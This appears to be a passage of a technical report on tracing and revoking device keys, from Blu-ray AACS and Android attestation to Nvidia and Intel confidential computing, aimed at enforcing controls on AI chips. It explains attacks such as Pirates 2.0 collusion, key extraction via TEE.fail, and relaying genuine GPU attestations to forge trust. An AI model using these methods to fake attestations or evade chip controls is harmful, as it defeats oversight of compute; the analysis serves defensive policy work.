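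TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection* reported the following month that a Russian company, Arusoft, had updated its copying program to handle them. Copies of *Fury* appeared online within hours. Arusoft implied that the program removed the tracing data, but nobody confirmed this. According to mike admin, every copy made with the program was the same version of the film. If so, the mark could at most have identified the player whose keys Arusoft was using, not the customers who made the copies.

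Studios used AACS 2.1 sparingly. In the thread *Stand By Me 4k aacs 2.1/c v70* (2019), mike admin counted three such discs that August, and a fourth, *Zombieland*, apparently followed in October. He called the discs "ridiculously expensive (or at least time-consuming) to make" and said they needed to come out in pairs to be effective. One possible reason is that 65,536 versions can carry only 16 bits of a player's identity, so two films would be needed to cover AACS's 31-bit player numbers.

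Most of this evidence comes from people who make copying tools, and it doesn't show whether a mark ever led AACS LA to a player. AACS LA had not commented when TorrentFreak published its article. Batori noted in *Full AACSess*, a 2023 talk at a hackers' congress, that AACS LA had released the specifications for the second version of AACS only to companies that signed strict confidentiality agreements.

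### Pirates 2.0

All these tracing methods weaken as the number of colluders grows. In 2009, Billet and Phan's *Traitors Collaborating in Public* described an attack called Pirates 2.0, in which a large group of strangers can collude without trusting one another. The need for trust had made such large groups seem unlikely. In the attack, each contributor publishes only keys that many other players also hold, and anyone can collect these keys and build a pirate player.

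In the eight-player tree, for example, players 5, 6, 7 and 8 all hold the label for B in the calculation that starts from A. If one of them publishes it, AACS LA can narrow the source only to those four. Likewise, one of players 1 to 4 can publish the label for C without being singled out. Anyone with both labels can compute the key for every "A minus" group. AACS LA could use smaller groups instead, but the block would then need more entries, and players have limited memory for reading it.

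Billet and Phan estimate that an attack on AACS would take a few thousand contributors, each hidden among about a million other users. Their estimate seems to contain an arithmetic error. They assume a 1 MB block with 21 bytes per entry, which would hold about 50,000 entries, but their calculation uses about 3,000. With the corrected number, their formulas give about 50,000 contributors, each sharing published keys with at least 21,000 player numbers. The attack would then be much less practical, but contributors would still be hard to identify.

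Sequence keys appear to have a similar weakness. If a different volunteer leaked each film, each leak would leave about 4 million suspects among a billion players, and later leaks would not narrow them down.

This kind of crowd is unlikely to form around AI chips, because extracting keys from them is expensive and they have few owners. A chip that generates its own private key shares no part of it with other chips, so publishing any recognisable part would reveal which chip it came from. That is another reason for a chip maker to prefer individual key pairs to the subset-difference method.

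### Permissions, proofs and shared secrets

How far these lessons apply to AI chips has to be inferred, and depends largely on whether a derived credential goes into a chip, comes out of one, or is the same for many chips.

An operating licence is a permission loaded into a chip. The licensing authority can include the chip's identity and a number that makes the licence valid only once before signing it. Other chips will then reject a copy, and anyone who finds the copy can see which chip the licence was issued for. Sharing licences is a problem only if the authority issues one licence for many chips or an attacker can make one chip pass for another.

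A chip signs each attestation with its device key, so a verifier can tell from the signature which chip's key was used, without variants or a halving procedure. If someone sold forged attestations made with an extracted key, an investigator could buy one and look up the matching certificate. Chips that shared a signing key would be harder to tell apart, like the players that could all compute Arnezami's processing key.

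But the signature doesn't show which machine the answer is used for. The owner of a genuine chip can pass it a verifier's request and then present the signed answer on behalf of another machine. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the answer is fresh. Tracing identifies the chip that signed, which may be working normally in a permitted place, but not the machine that used the answer. Revoking the signing chip stops the relay only until the owner finds another genuine chip.

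A decrypted model file is a secret shared by many chips. Like a title key, it doesn't show which device decrypted it unless each copy is different. A developer could mark the copies by making small changes to the weights. This would be easier than marking films in one respect, because a developer that sends files over a network can make a separate copy for every customer. Twenty-four two-way choices would be enough to distinguish the 16.8 million chips in the earlier example. But the mark would have to identify the source from a single file, since a developer may never see a second leak.

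The mark would also be easier to damage than a key. Averaging the weights of two copies of a model, or training one copy a little further, might blur the mark and leave a model that still works. In a large cluster, thousands of chips would probably hold the same copy, so the mark would identify the customer but not the chip. That might be enough to end a contract or leave the customer out of the next release, but it would not recover the leaked model.

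These methods also can't trace a smuggler who trains models on an isolated cluster and keeps them there, because this leaves no leaked key, proof or file to examine.

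## Android phones: from shared factory keys to short-lived certificates

AACS allowed all copies of a disc-playing program to share one set of keys. Android went further and required phones to share keys, so that nobody could track an owner by their phone's key. Google has since been replacing the shared keys with individual keys and certificates that expire within weeks.

### One key for 100,000 phones

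A bank may want to know that its app is running on a genuine, unmodified phone before it lets a customer send money. Android key attestation lets it check. The app has the phone create a key pair in its secure hardware, which is isolated from the rest of the phone. The secure hardware creates a certificate that describes the new key and the state of the operating system, and signs it with a separate attestation key. The bank's server, acting as the verifier, follows a chain of certificates from this one up to a Google root certificate.

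Phones have been able to do this since Android 7.0, released in 2016. Manufacturers had to install a batch attestation key from Google in every phone they produced with Android 8.0 or later (Barnes and Willden, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, 2019).

Any app that requests an attestation receives the certificate of the attestation key. If each phone had its own permanent key, companies could compare certificates and recognise the same phone in different apps. To prevent this, the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials*, part of the compatibility rules for Android devices, requires phones to share each key widely enough that it can't identify a single phone. The rule sets no strict minimum, but a manufacturer can comply by using one key for the first 100,000 phones of a model, after which it may change keys every 100,000. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials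 on Android* (2026) treats 100,000 as the minimum number of phones that share a key.

Google generated these keys and sent them to manufacturers, who loaded them into phones on the production line. Some manufacturers did not protect the keys well enough, according to *Leaked Keyboxes*, documentation from A-SIT Plus, a company that makes software for checking attestations. Another device with a copy of a leaked key could produce attestations that seemed to come from a phone in the batch. A-SIT Plus adds that many phones store their factory keys in a form that is useless on any other device, so not all such keys are necessarily vulnerable to leaking.

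A-SIT Plus also thinks that the leaks do little harm to most services. A criminal who wanted to defraud bank customers in bulk would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys, and phishing is cheaper. The keys are more useful to someone who has modified their own phone and wants it to pass as unmodified. A chip smuggler would be in a similar position, since they would control the hardware and need false attestations only for their own machines.

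A leaked batch key is also poor evidence for tracing, because 100,000 phones share it and it may have leaked from the factory instead of a phone.

### The public list of revoked keys

Google originally put the address of a conventional certificate revocation list in each batch certificate. Barnes and Willden found that system too inflexible, and in 2019 Google introduced a single public file listing every attestation key that is no longer valid.

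Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, a guide for app makers, describes the format of Google's list of revoked and suspended certificates. Each entry has a certificate's serial number and a status of "revoked" (permanent) or "suspended" (temporary). It can also include the certificate's expiry date, a reason such as a leaked key or a software flaw, and a comment of up to 140 characters. One sample entry is for a key stored on an insecure system.

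The list works only if each company that relies on attestation downloads it and looks up every certificate in the chain. The guide tells developers to do this on a server, because a compromised phone could interfere with a check run on the phone itself.

Google discovers leaked keys by analysing attestations in circulation, spotting keys on social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from security researchers. It usually adds a leaked key to its revocation list within several days of discovering it. Community reports cited by A-SIT Plus suggest that traded keys often keep working for a few days to a couple of weeks. A key that a thief kept private and used sparingly would probably last longer.

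Revoking a batch key affects every phone that shares it. The phones still make calls and run apps, but their attestations fail with any verifier that checks the revocation list. The Android Open Source Project's *Security-Related HALs* lists this "coarse-grained revocation" among the main disadvantages of batch keys.

Google's policy is to consider how many phones a revocation would affect, and usually to wait if it can securely give those phones new keys first, much as AACS LA waited for WinDVD users to update. A large batch therefore gives someone who steals its key some protection, because the case for delay is stronger when more phones share the key.

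### Phones that lost trust

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of uncompromised phones affected by a revoked batch key. The entries in Google's list don't include batch sizes.

The clearest candidate is a 2024 incident involving Play Integrity, a Google service that uses attestation and other signals to give apps a verdict on a phone. Google's *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2024) reports that some phones failed its checks because of a security incident that lasted from 18 October to 7 November, and that Google was working on a fix with a manufacturer. On 1 November Google added that more phones had stopped receiving the strongest verdict, and that this was intentional. In *Google Wallet*, a thread on the Asus support forum, Bodyandre7 reported that payments had stopped working on an unmodified phone that day. This would fit the revocation of a batch key, but Google's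 notice doesn't mention one.

Owners depended on their phone's manufacturer to restore trust. A volunteer on Google's support forum, quoted by TechIssuesToday, said that most manufacturers had got their phones recertified after Google found security problems, but that other brands might offer almost no support.

In a later case, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that unmodified Google phones from the Pixel 4 to the Pixel 5a could no longer make contactless payments. A support agent allegedly said that 17,000 users were affected and that there was no fix. A forum volunteer claimed that Google had revoked trust in the Pixel 4 range over "severe security issues". Google has confirmed neither statement.

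Another possible explanation is Google's rule on security updates. Since May 2025, a phone with Android 13 or later has needed a security update from the past year to get Play Integrity's strongest verdict, and updates for the Pixel 4 ended in October 2022. PiunikaWeb doubts that age fully explains the problem because some Pixel 3 phones still pass, but the rule doesn't apply to the Pixel 3, which never received Android 13. A stronger objection is that the rule should affect every phone of the listed models, while a message from Google support refers to "a small number".

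The update rule probably took the strongest verdict away from more phones than any known key leak did. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that the rule reduced the number of these verdicts by about 14.5%.

### How a phone gets its certificates now

In the replacement system, Remote Key Provisioning, each phone has its own permanent secret, which it uses only to request certificates for temporary attestation keys. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) and the project's later documents describe the process.

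1. Each phone has a unique secret from manufacture, and its secure hardware derives a key pair from it. The private key never leaves the hardware.
2. The manufacturer reads out the public key and uploads it to Google. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* also lets a manufacturer certify the public key itself, if its factory passes a security audit.
3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the secure hardware generates a set of attestation key pairs. Google's server sends a nonce, and the hardware signs a request that contains the nonce and the new public keys.
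4. The server checks the request against the phone's registered public key and returns certificates that lead up to Google's root.
5. The phone stores the certificates and uses a different attestation key for each app. It asks for more when it runs out or when the certificates expire.

In 2022 Bires expected certificates to last up to two months. By August 2026, Google was giving a rotation period of 14 days.

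This design protects privacy without batches, because different apps on the same phone get different keys, which soon change. Google has also divided its server so that the part that identifies the phone has no access to the attestation keys in the request. Organisations that pooled their records could link two attestations only if the same app produced both within the same 14 days.

Google can revoke a phone by refusing its next request for certificates. Once the phone's current certificates expire, verifiers will reject it without having to check a revocation list. This is implicit revocation because the phone lacks something it needs, just as a revoked Blu-ray player cannot get the key to a new disc. Google can also refuse all phones that run software with a known security hole. Bires gives recovery as one of the two main reasons for the change to short-lived certificates. A phone with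 repaired software can request new certificates, whereas the owner of a phone with a revoked batch key may have no way to make it trusted again.

### A slow changeover

The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning* dates the system to Android 12, released in 2021. Bires announced that Android 13 would require it. According to Android Developers, however, support was still optional in Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16 must rely on it entirely. Android 16 was released in 2025, nearly four years after Android 12.

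Most phones that left the factory with batch keys still have them, so both systems are in use in 2026. Phones with Remote Key Provisioning began to receive certificates under a new Google root in February 2026 and have used only that root since 10 April, while phones with factory keys stay on the old one. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* warns that every organisation that checks attestations needs to add the new root. A verifier without it would reject phones with Remote Key Provisioning, which have the safer keys.

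The separate roots also make it easier for a verifier to refuse factory keys. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable for high-security services to prefer or require Remote Key Provisioning. A bank that required it would no longer have to worry about leaked batch keys, but it would turn away customers with older phones. A chip maker that introduced renewal would face the same choice for as long as its earlier chips stayed in use.

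### What renewal changed

Factories no longer handle secret attestation keys, and Google can revoke one phone without affecting 100,000 others. A stolen factory key works until somebody notices the theft, but a temporary key stops working when its certificate expires, even if nobody has noticed.

Renewal doesn't help if a thief extracts the phone's permanent secret. The thief can then request new certificates in the phone's name, and Google will keep supplying them until it learns of the theft and blocks that phone's public key. The real phone then loses trust too, probably permanently, because nobody can change the secret. The Android Open Source Project plans to reduce this risk in phases. In the second phase, only code built permanently into the chip can use the secret. In the third, the chip's maker also registers or certifies the public key, which should make it harder for someone at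 a phone factory to register a key that doesn't belong to a real phone.

The privacy protections also limit tracing. Bires states that Google can't link an attestation key to the phone that requested it. If Google finds that a key is being misused, it can revoke the key's certificate, but it apparently can't tell which phone to refuse new certificates.

An authority for AI chips could record which chip received each certificate, which Google chooses not to do. It could also watch for copies. If it expected one request from each chip every 14 days and received two, someone might have cloned the chip's secret. A careful thief could avoid detection by stopping the original chip from renewing, but would then have only one working identity for two machines.

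Renewal also makes phones dependent on a server. Public outage records for Remote Key Provisioning are lacking, but Google lists 16 incidents affecting Play Integrity between August 2023 and September 2026. One that began on 23 June 2026 lasted 15 days and 6 hours, though users could still reach the service with errors and delays. If the certificate server failed completely for that long, 14-day certificates would expire before it recovered.

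Owners can do little about a server-side fault. In July 2026 Android Authority reported that Google Wallet was refusing payments on some Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones that appeared fully certified. Resetting the phones didn't help, and a support agent told one user that Google had deployed a fix on its servers. Some users suspected that attestation was the cause, but Google has not confirmed this. When hardware attestation is unavailable, Play Integrity can soften the failure by using other signals to issue a temporary verdict.

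### Why data-centre chips don't need batches

The privacy case for batch keys is much weaker for AI chips in a data centre than for phones. A phone usually belongs to one person, who carries it everywhere and uses it with dozens of unrelated companies. An AI chip usually belongs to a company and may serve many customers in a day, so its identity reveals little about any one customer.

A cloud customer who saw permanent chip identities could still tell when it had been given the same machine twice, and customers who compared the identities they saw might estimate the size of the provider's fleet. Intel developed anonymous group signatures to protect the privacy of individual processors. But a cloud company could avoid most of these confidentiality problems by checking its chips' attestations itself and giving customers short-lived certificates, or by using a different temporary key for each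 customer, as Android does for each app.

Revoking a batch key would also be far more costly for AI chips than for phones. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Google TPUs shipped in one quarter would amount to eight batches of 100,000, the Android batch size. If each chip cost $30,000, revoking one batch key would withdraw trust from $3 billion of hardware.

Chips in an isolated cluster could still renew their certificates. Google notes that a phone's secure hardware contains no server addresses and only signs a standard request, which ordinary software then delivers. Staff at an isolated data centre could similarly carry requests out and certificates back on a storage device, although doing this every two weeks would be tedious and would open a small path into the cluster.

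A phone's owner notices an expired certificate because banks and payment services demand attestations. Nobody demands them from a smuggler who trains models on their own cluster, so expiry would matter to the smuggler only if the chip also needed an operating licence.

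## Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors: certificates, extracted keys and borrowed attestations

Nvidia gives each data-centre GPU its own key, whereas Android phones shared keys in batches. Each H100 also has its own certificate, and Nvidia runs a service where verifiers can check whether it has revoked either. Intel also certifies its server processors individually. Much of what is needed to revoke a single AI chip's identity therefore already exists.

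Nvidia and Intel built their confidential computing features for cloud customers. A company that rents a server may not want the cloud provider to read its data or model, so the company runs its software in a confidential virtual machine. The server's processor encrypts this machine's memory, which should prevent even the people who run the server from reading it. Intel's version of the technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with the H100, which exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine. Before the customer's software sends any secret data, it checks one attestation from the processor and another from the GPU.

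### How an H100 proves its identity

Nvidia has published few details of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the exchanges between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents.

Nvidia burns a unique, permanent device identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture. Apparently only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key, which signs its reports. Different firmware should therefore give a different attestation key. A thief who stole only the attestation key could forge reports for one version of the firmware, and Nvidia could then tell verifiers to reject that version, but a thief who stole the fused key could certify new attestation keys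 at will.

To check a report, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates. The last column of the table is inferred from the order of the chain.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What Nvidia would cut off by revoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | One GPU, with its current firmware |
| Device identity | The GPU | One GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's driver | Every GPU certified under it |
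| Model | Nvidia's driver | Probably every GPU of that model |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | Every GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier ignores it because someone who had tampered with the driver could have inserted a false one. The verifier sends requests to Nvidia's status service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.

The verifier only then requests the GPU's report, which has room for 64 measurements. It downloads Nvidia's reference values for the GPU's driver and start-up firmware and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can declare the GPU ready for confidential work.

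### What happens to a revoked GPU

The status service launched in July 2023 and has covered the H100 from the start, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. A year later, Nvidia extended it to the switches that connect GPUs to one another.

For each certificate, the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The example answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, which is about a certificate for reference values, is valid for one day. If answers about GPUs last as long, a revocation would reach every verifier within about a day. By comparison, an Android phone that Google has refused to renew can keep its certificates for up to two weeks.

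Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier reports to the user, including each certificate's expiry date and the reason for any revocation. When Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Replacing an AI chip is expensive, but a software update can't change a key in the fuses. Software faults are much cheaper to fix. Nvidia can revoke a version of the driver or the start-up firmware, and the user then has to switch to another.

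Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold instead of revoking it, much as Google can suspend one. This would suit a chip that Nvidia suspects is compromised but has not yet inspected. A certificate on hold produces a warning, and attestation normally fails. But Nvidia's *Introduction* to its command-line tool describes an option, off by default, that lets whoever runs the check continue anyway. An older Python tool has a similar option, which Nvidia describes only for the certificates on reference files.

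The system depends heavily on Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's remote verification service returns an error if it can't get a certificate's status. For isolated sites, Nvidia offers a product that stores certificate statuses locally (*Customer-Managed Attestation*), though a stored status can be out of date. Intel says its own verification service gets the certificate's status from Nvidia even when it checks a GPU's report itself instead of forwarding it to Nvidia's cloud service.

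Revocation doesn't stop a GPU from computing, because Nvidia only changes an entry on its own server and sends the GPU no command. A cloud provider could still rent a revoked H100 to customers who don't ask for attestation. Someone who trains models on smuggled H100s can leave confidential mode off and would probably never find out that Nvidia had revoked them.

### Intel's anonymous signatures

Intel's earlier attestation system, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), served SGX, which protects parts of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel put processors into large groups, and a verifier used a single public key to check signatures from any processor in a group, so it learned that a genuine Intel processor had signed the report but not which one.

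This gave owners the same kind of privacy as Android's batch keys, but each processor had its own private key. Extracting one key did not by itself expose the others, and Intel could revoke that key without revoking the whole group.

Intel could revoke a leaked key even though the signatures were anonymous. Each signature contained a number *B* and a value *K* = *B*^*f*, where *f* was the processor's secret. If someone published a stolen *f*, Intel added it to a list of leaked keys. A verifier could then raise *B* to the power of each listed *f* and reject the signature if any result equalled *K*.

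If Intel instead had a suspicious signature but did not know which key had made it, it could add the signature to a revocation list. Whenever a processor signed a report, it also had to prove that it had not produced any signature on the list. It did this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier without revealing the processor's secret. The processor that had made a listed signature could not produce this proof, so it was shut out even though nobody knew which processor it was. Each signature added to the list made the proofs longer. As a last resort, Intel could revoke a whole group of processors, which would also shut out the honest ones.

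EPID's signature list is unusual because it allows revocation without tracing. An authority for AI chips would usually want to know which chip had leaked, so that it could ask the owner what happened. But governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty might prefer a system that excludes a compromised chip without revealing which data centre it belongs to.

### One certificate for each processor

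Intel ended its EPID attestation service for SGX in April 2025. SGX on servers and TDX now use certificates that identify the processor. Intel issues a certificate for each processor's certification key. That key certifies an attestation key on the same machine, and the attestation key signs the reports. Intel publishes an ordinary revocation list for the certificates.

A processor calculates its certification key from a permanent secret and the version numbers of its security software, including its microcode (low-level instructions that Intel can update). When Intel fixes a security flaw, each updated processor calculates a new key that the old software cannot calculate, and Intel issues a certificate for the new key. Intel also tells verifiers to treat the old version as out of date.

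A flaw can affect every processor of a given generation, so this amounts to re-certifying the generation. Intel doesn't need to know whose keys leaked, because any key stolen through the flaw belongs to the old version and verifiers can reject it on that basis. AACS LA similarly moved all WinDVD users to new keys, but it then revoked the old keys itself, whereas Intel lets each verifier decide whether to reject them.

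Verifiers may well accept out-of-date processors. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are drafting a common format for attestation results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample result that labels the processor "OutOfDate" and lists two security advisories that apply to it, but still gives a positive overall verdict. The sample only illustrates the format, but a strict verifier would reject every honest customer whose cloud provider had been slow to install an update, which is an obvious reason to accept such machines.

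### A verifier that skipped the list

Some verifiers have not checked for revoked keys. Phala Network makes dstack, a program for running ordinary applications in confidential virtual machines. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) found that the library dstack used to check Intel attestations made no revocation checks. Phala had rewritten Intel's library in another programming language and left out these checks, although Intel's documentation includes them among the minimum steps.

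An attacker with a key that Intel had already revoked could therefore have passed the library's checks. When zkSecurity downloaded Intel's list of revoked certificates in June 2025, some were marked "Key Compromise". The two entries that zkSecurity reproduced have the same timestamp as the list, so the dates probably don't show when the keys leaked. The list was valid for a month, so a verifier that waited for it to expire before downloading the next one could trust a newly revoked processor for weeks.

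zkSecurity rated the problem as low in severity, and Phala added the checks. The rating seems generous, given that the missing step was the only thing that gave Intel's revocations any effect in dstack. zkSecurity also came across the fault somewhat by luck, because a full review of the library was outside the audit's scope.

### What TEE.fail achieved

In October 2025 university researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on the processors used for confidential computing. The name comes from "trusted execution environment", the general term for this kind of protected hardware. The attacker needs physical access to the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

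Researchers extracted the certification key from an Intel machine that verifiers rated "UpToDate", the best rating available. With that key they could sign false SGX and TDX reports describing protections that were not in place. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that the attack took about 15 minutes and that one forged report passed at the highest level despite containing nonsensical measurements. A verifier that compared the measurements with known good values would have caught that report, but an attacker can fill in the good values just as easily.

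The researchers attacked two applications built on dstack without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. One of the applications was a chat interface for a language model, and its users would have seen valid attestations for both the processor and the GPU while the model ran with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain that keeps its users' data encrypted. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key. The researchers got that key from a single machine, without using the processor's certification key. Revoking the machine's certificate would not have disabled the stolen master key, which works on any computer, so Secret would have had to replace the key on every validating computer.

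AMD's processors were also vulnerable. On one of them, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine.

### The vendors' position, and the leaked keys

Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside what their products protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement says the research does not change the company's earlier position on such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that it could not fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with a microcode update.

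Nvidia's protection is meant to withstand someone who tampers with the connection between processor and GPU or unplugs the GPU but, according to Gu and colleagues, not someone who opens the chip's packaging and probes the inside. They consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

This is a sensible limit for ordinary cloud computing. A bank that rents servers from Amazon worries about hackers and dishonest staff, and it can rely on guards, contracts and courts to stop Amazon from attacking its own machines. In enforcement against smugglers, however, the suspect has the chip in a private building and can spend as long as necessary attacking it.

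Intel did not say in its announcement whether it had revoked the keys that the researchers extracted, and nobody seems to have confirmed it publicly. Intel could easily have revoked them, because the researchers knew which machines they had used and reported their work to the company, but it could not expect such a report from a criminal.

Revoking those keys would have achieved little anyway. The attack works on a whole range of processors, so an attacker who loses one key can buy another server and extract a new one. Re-certification doesn't help either, because it only helps if the update also fixes the vulnerability that exposed the key. Here the vulnerability remains and the attacker still has the machine, so the new key would be as exposed as the old one, just as new keys in an unrepaired copy of WinDVD would have been.

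### Which chip a false report leads to

Each processor has its own certificate, so once somebody recognises even a single report as forged, they can identify the processor whose key the attacker extracted. A verifier that kept its old reports could also search them for everything else signed under the same certificate.

A forged report is hard to recognise because it looks exactly like a genuine one and its signature is valid. Investigators might notice that one processor seems to be in use in two places, or find a machine whose contents don't match its reports.

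Tracing a relayed report leads to an intact GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 news article, explains that relaying works because Nvidia's GPUs do not tie their reports to a particular virtual machine. The attacker could own the intact GPU or rent it from a cloud provider for an hour.

| False evidence | Chip that the certificate identifies | Result of revoking that chip |
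|---|---|---|
| Processor report forged with an extracted key | The processor that lost its key | The key stops working wherever verifiers check, and the attacker needs another server |
| GPU report forged with an extracted key, which TEE.fail did not involve | The GPU that lost its key | The same, but another GPU would cost far more |
| Genuine GPU report, relayed | An intact GPU that may belong to someone else | The owner has a stranded chip, and the attacker borrows another |

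If Nvidia revoked the rented GPU, the cloud provider would have to retire it from confidential computing or replace it, at a cost of perhaps $30,000, even though the chip was working properly and the provider had done nothing wrong. The attacker would lose only an hour's rent. It would be better to ask the provider which customer was using the GPU when it signed the report. The GPU's certificate leads to the provider, whose billing records may identify the attacker.

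Putting the certificate on hold while someone checks those records would do less lasting damage than revoking it, but attestation would still fail for the provider's next customer.

### Tying the GPU to the processor

One response is to bind the two attestations together, so that nobody can combine a processor's report from one machine with a GPU's report from another. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one such design. The virtual machine first obtains the GPU's report, then puts it and details of the machine into a field that the processor signs as part of its own report. A separate server releases the key to the virtual machine's encrypted disk only after checking the evidence.

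This works well if the processor is sound. The processor's report shows which software is running in the virtual machine, and unmodified software will pass on a GPU's report only if it is connected to that GPU. An attacker who changed the software to accept a borrowed report would also change the measurements, so the server would withhold the disk key.

But the link between the two reports depends on the processor's signature. Someone with an extracted Intel key can put a borrowed GPU report into a forged processor report and sign the result, so binding alone would not have stopped TEE.fail. In Nvidia's design, the GPU likewise relies on the confidential virtual machine to set up its protection, and Gu and colleagues warn that breaking the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's security. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest facts about AI models and their training, assumes that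 the processor and the H100 can be trusted, and it excludes physical attacks and swapped GPUs.

Under the draft by Kostal and colleagues, a result can at least include a field that records whether all the parts are provably bound to one another ("true", "false" or "unknown"). Under its all-or-nothing approach, the customer should release secrets only if every processor and GPU passes, so one revoked GPU would disqualify an otherwise sound machine.

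The draft assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check, and the cloud provider has to block any attempt. It also assumes that the GPUs do not pass confidential data directly to one another. Large models depend on fast direct links between GPUs, so this version would not suit the clusters that governments care about most.

A combined result is a derived credential, and the sample in the draft is valid for eight hours. A service that relied on it without checking again could keep trusting a GPU for almost eight hours after Nvidia had revoked it. The draft is a work in progress, and the May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November unless its editors replaced it.

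### Listing the machines to trust

The other response is to accept only machines in known premises, rather than any genuine processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest allowlisting specific processors and checking where a machine is. Intel can revoke a key only after somebody notices that it has leaked, but a verifier with an allowlist rejects an attacker's server from the start, even if its attestation looks valid.

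Blockchain networks quickly moved in this direction. Some had let anyone with a valid attestation join, including people with a server at home. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

Somebody has to vouch for the machines on the list, because an ordinary TDX attestation contains no evidence of where the processor is. According to the same essay, a report from Google's cloud carries no Google signature to show that the machine belongs to Google. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature, but its system is harder for outsiders to check in other respects.

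Intel has designed a general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement. *Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, a company that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, explains how it works. Each processor has a permanent number, and each server creates a second number when it first starts.

1. The data-centre operator records the permanent numbers of the processors it buys.
2. It signs a statement that the server with a particular second number belongs to it.
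3. The server includes its second number in every attestation.
4. The verifier looks for a signed statement from a trusted operator with the same number.

An operator who sells the server resets it to factory settings. The server then creates a new second number, which does not match the old statement. The operator can also revoke the statement directly.

A reset could also help after a leak. If someone extracted a key from a listed server and its operator then regained control of the machine, the operator could reset it, endorse the new number and withdraw the old endorsement. The server would be usable again, and verifiers would reject forgeries under the old identity. They would have to know about the withdrawal, however, so they would again need an up-to-date list. The H100's key is fused into the chip and can't be replaced this way.

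When the essay appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools. The essay predicted that operators would wait until Intel built the endorsement into the attestation itself, to avoid building a system they would soon have to replace. AMD had announced nothing equivalent.

Flashbots has also developed a method that doesn't rely on the operator's list of processors. Many servers contain a separate security chip whose certificate can be traced to the infrastructure provider. Both that chip and the confidential virtual machine record measurements as the system starts, and some of these overlap. The virtual machine's attestation also contains a fingerprint of the security chip's key. If the fingerprint or the overlapping measurements don't match, the evidence came from two different machines. Flashbots has a prototype on Google's cloud, but the method works only where the provider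 gives customers access to the security chip.

A group of blockchain companies has tried a simpler approach called Proof of Cloud, in which people go and confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. According to the essay, this was the only level of the scheme in operation, and checking processors one by one scales poorly.

It might scale well enough for AI chips. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and an inspector could confirm thousands of expensive chips in one visit to a large data centre. The list would need to cover the GPUs as well as the processors beside them, but each H100 already has an individual certificate that an authority could add to the list. A verifier could then reject a report relayed from any GPU outside the listed premises, but not a report relayed from a GPU that the attacker had rented inside them.

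An allowlist still depends on the physical security of the buildings on it. An employee who spent 15 minutes alone with a listed server could extract a key that verifiers trust more than most. Allowlists also disadvantage small owners. Verifiers might refuse genuine, uncompromised hardware owned by a university with a few dozen GPUs, or by a company that bought its chips second-hand, until a recognised operator or inspector vouched for it.

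## Location checks and GPU fingerprints: finding out which chip leaked

A smuggler who extracts a GPU's key won't report it as the TEE.fail researchers did or post it on a forum as Arnezami did. An authority would need its own ways to find out that a chip has moved, or that something else is using the chip's key.

### How a reply time limits distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the leading proposal, which relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place (a landmark) would send the chip a nonce, as in ordinary attestation, then check the signed reply and measure how long it took.

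Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes 10 ms to travel from a landmark to the chip and back, it had at most 5 ms to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. A cautious regulator might allow for radio links, which can carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. The same 10 ms round trip would then put the chip within 1,500 km.

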